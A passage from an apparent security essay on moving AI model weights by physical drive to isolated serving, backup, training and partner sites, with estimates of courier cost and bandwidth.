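That is progress, but it doesn't settle the feasibility question. Anthropic didn't publish how much productivity it lost, and it said it had not focused on the physical controls, which matter most once weights travel on drives. It neither repeated nor withdrew its doubts from May. It also didn't say whether the isolated systems would serve customers or only its own staff, or how the weights would get to them. Starting with inference makes sense, though, because a finished model changes much less often than one in training.

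### Where drives are worth the trouble

Delivering weights to ten serving sites each month, with two couriers on each 12-hour round trip, takes 240 person-hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. These deliveries let the developer close the exempt route into every serving site, but it can no longer open a new region within minutes when traffic rises. It has to place copies in advance, and each site needs a spare encrypted copy in case its storage fails.

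A public service would still need a connection to exchange text with its users. The SL5 Network avoids this problem because it has no outside users. A commercial site could be isolated only in the sense that no route out of it is fast enough to transfer the weights, and it would depend on the compression described earlier to keep its egress limit low.

Backups are probably the easiest transfers to move to physical media, because they protect against rare disasters and it hardly matters if one arrives six hours late. Even a 10-terabyte training checkpoint fits on a few drives, so a courier could take one off site every day. Unlike cloud storage, drives on a shelf can't be read with a stolen password. The LastPass attacker, who worked entirely through an engineer's credentials, would have found nothing to download. The developer should occasionally restore a model from the drives, since an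 untested backup may not work.

A developer that keeps its training and generation machines in one building needs no transfers between sites and loses no training speed. But the building and its power supply limit the size of its largest training run, and it can't use idle machines elsewhere to generate training data. For a company short of computing power, these limits may cost more than couriers would.

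Training across enclaves looks much harder, and the published results support Thiergart and colleagues' warning. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a form of DiLoCo, in which each trainer takes several steps alone before the trainers combine their changes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per round. With a trillion parameters, each would send about 230 gigabytes per round, which would take almost three days at 1 megabyte per second.

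A drive could easily carry that much, but the trainers' weights would drift apart between deliveries. The longest stable interval Miahi and Belilovsky found was eight steps between exchanges, and only four for one of their models. At one step every ten minutes, exchanging drives daily would leave 144 steps between exchanges. Their limit came partly from having all the generators share one model that changed only at each exchange. Separate generators at each site, updated locally, might allow longer intervals, but Miahi and Belilovsky left other ways of updating the generators to future work.

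**Partner delivery.** Developers send new models to partners only occasionally, so delivering them by hand is practical, as OpenAI showed at Los Alamos. Drives work best when the partner's site is also isolated, as it is at Los Alamos. A large cloud company can copy the weights from a drive to its other regions over its own network, which again allows fast transfers, now on machines the developer doesn't control. To prevent that, the developer would have to deliver to each region separately and get the partner to agree not to move the weights between them.
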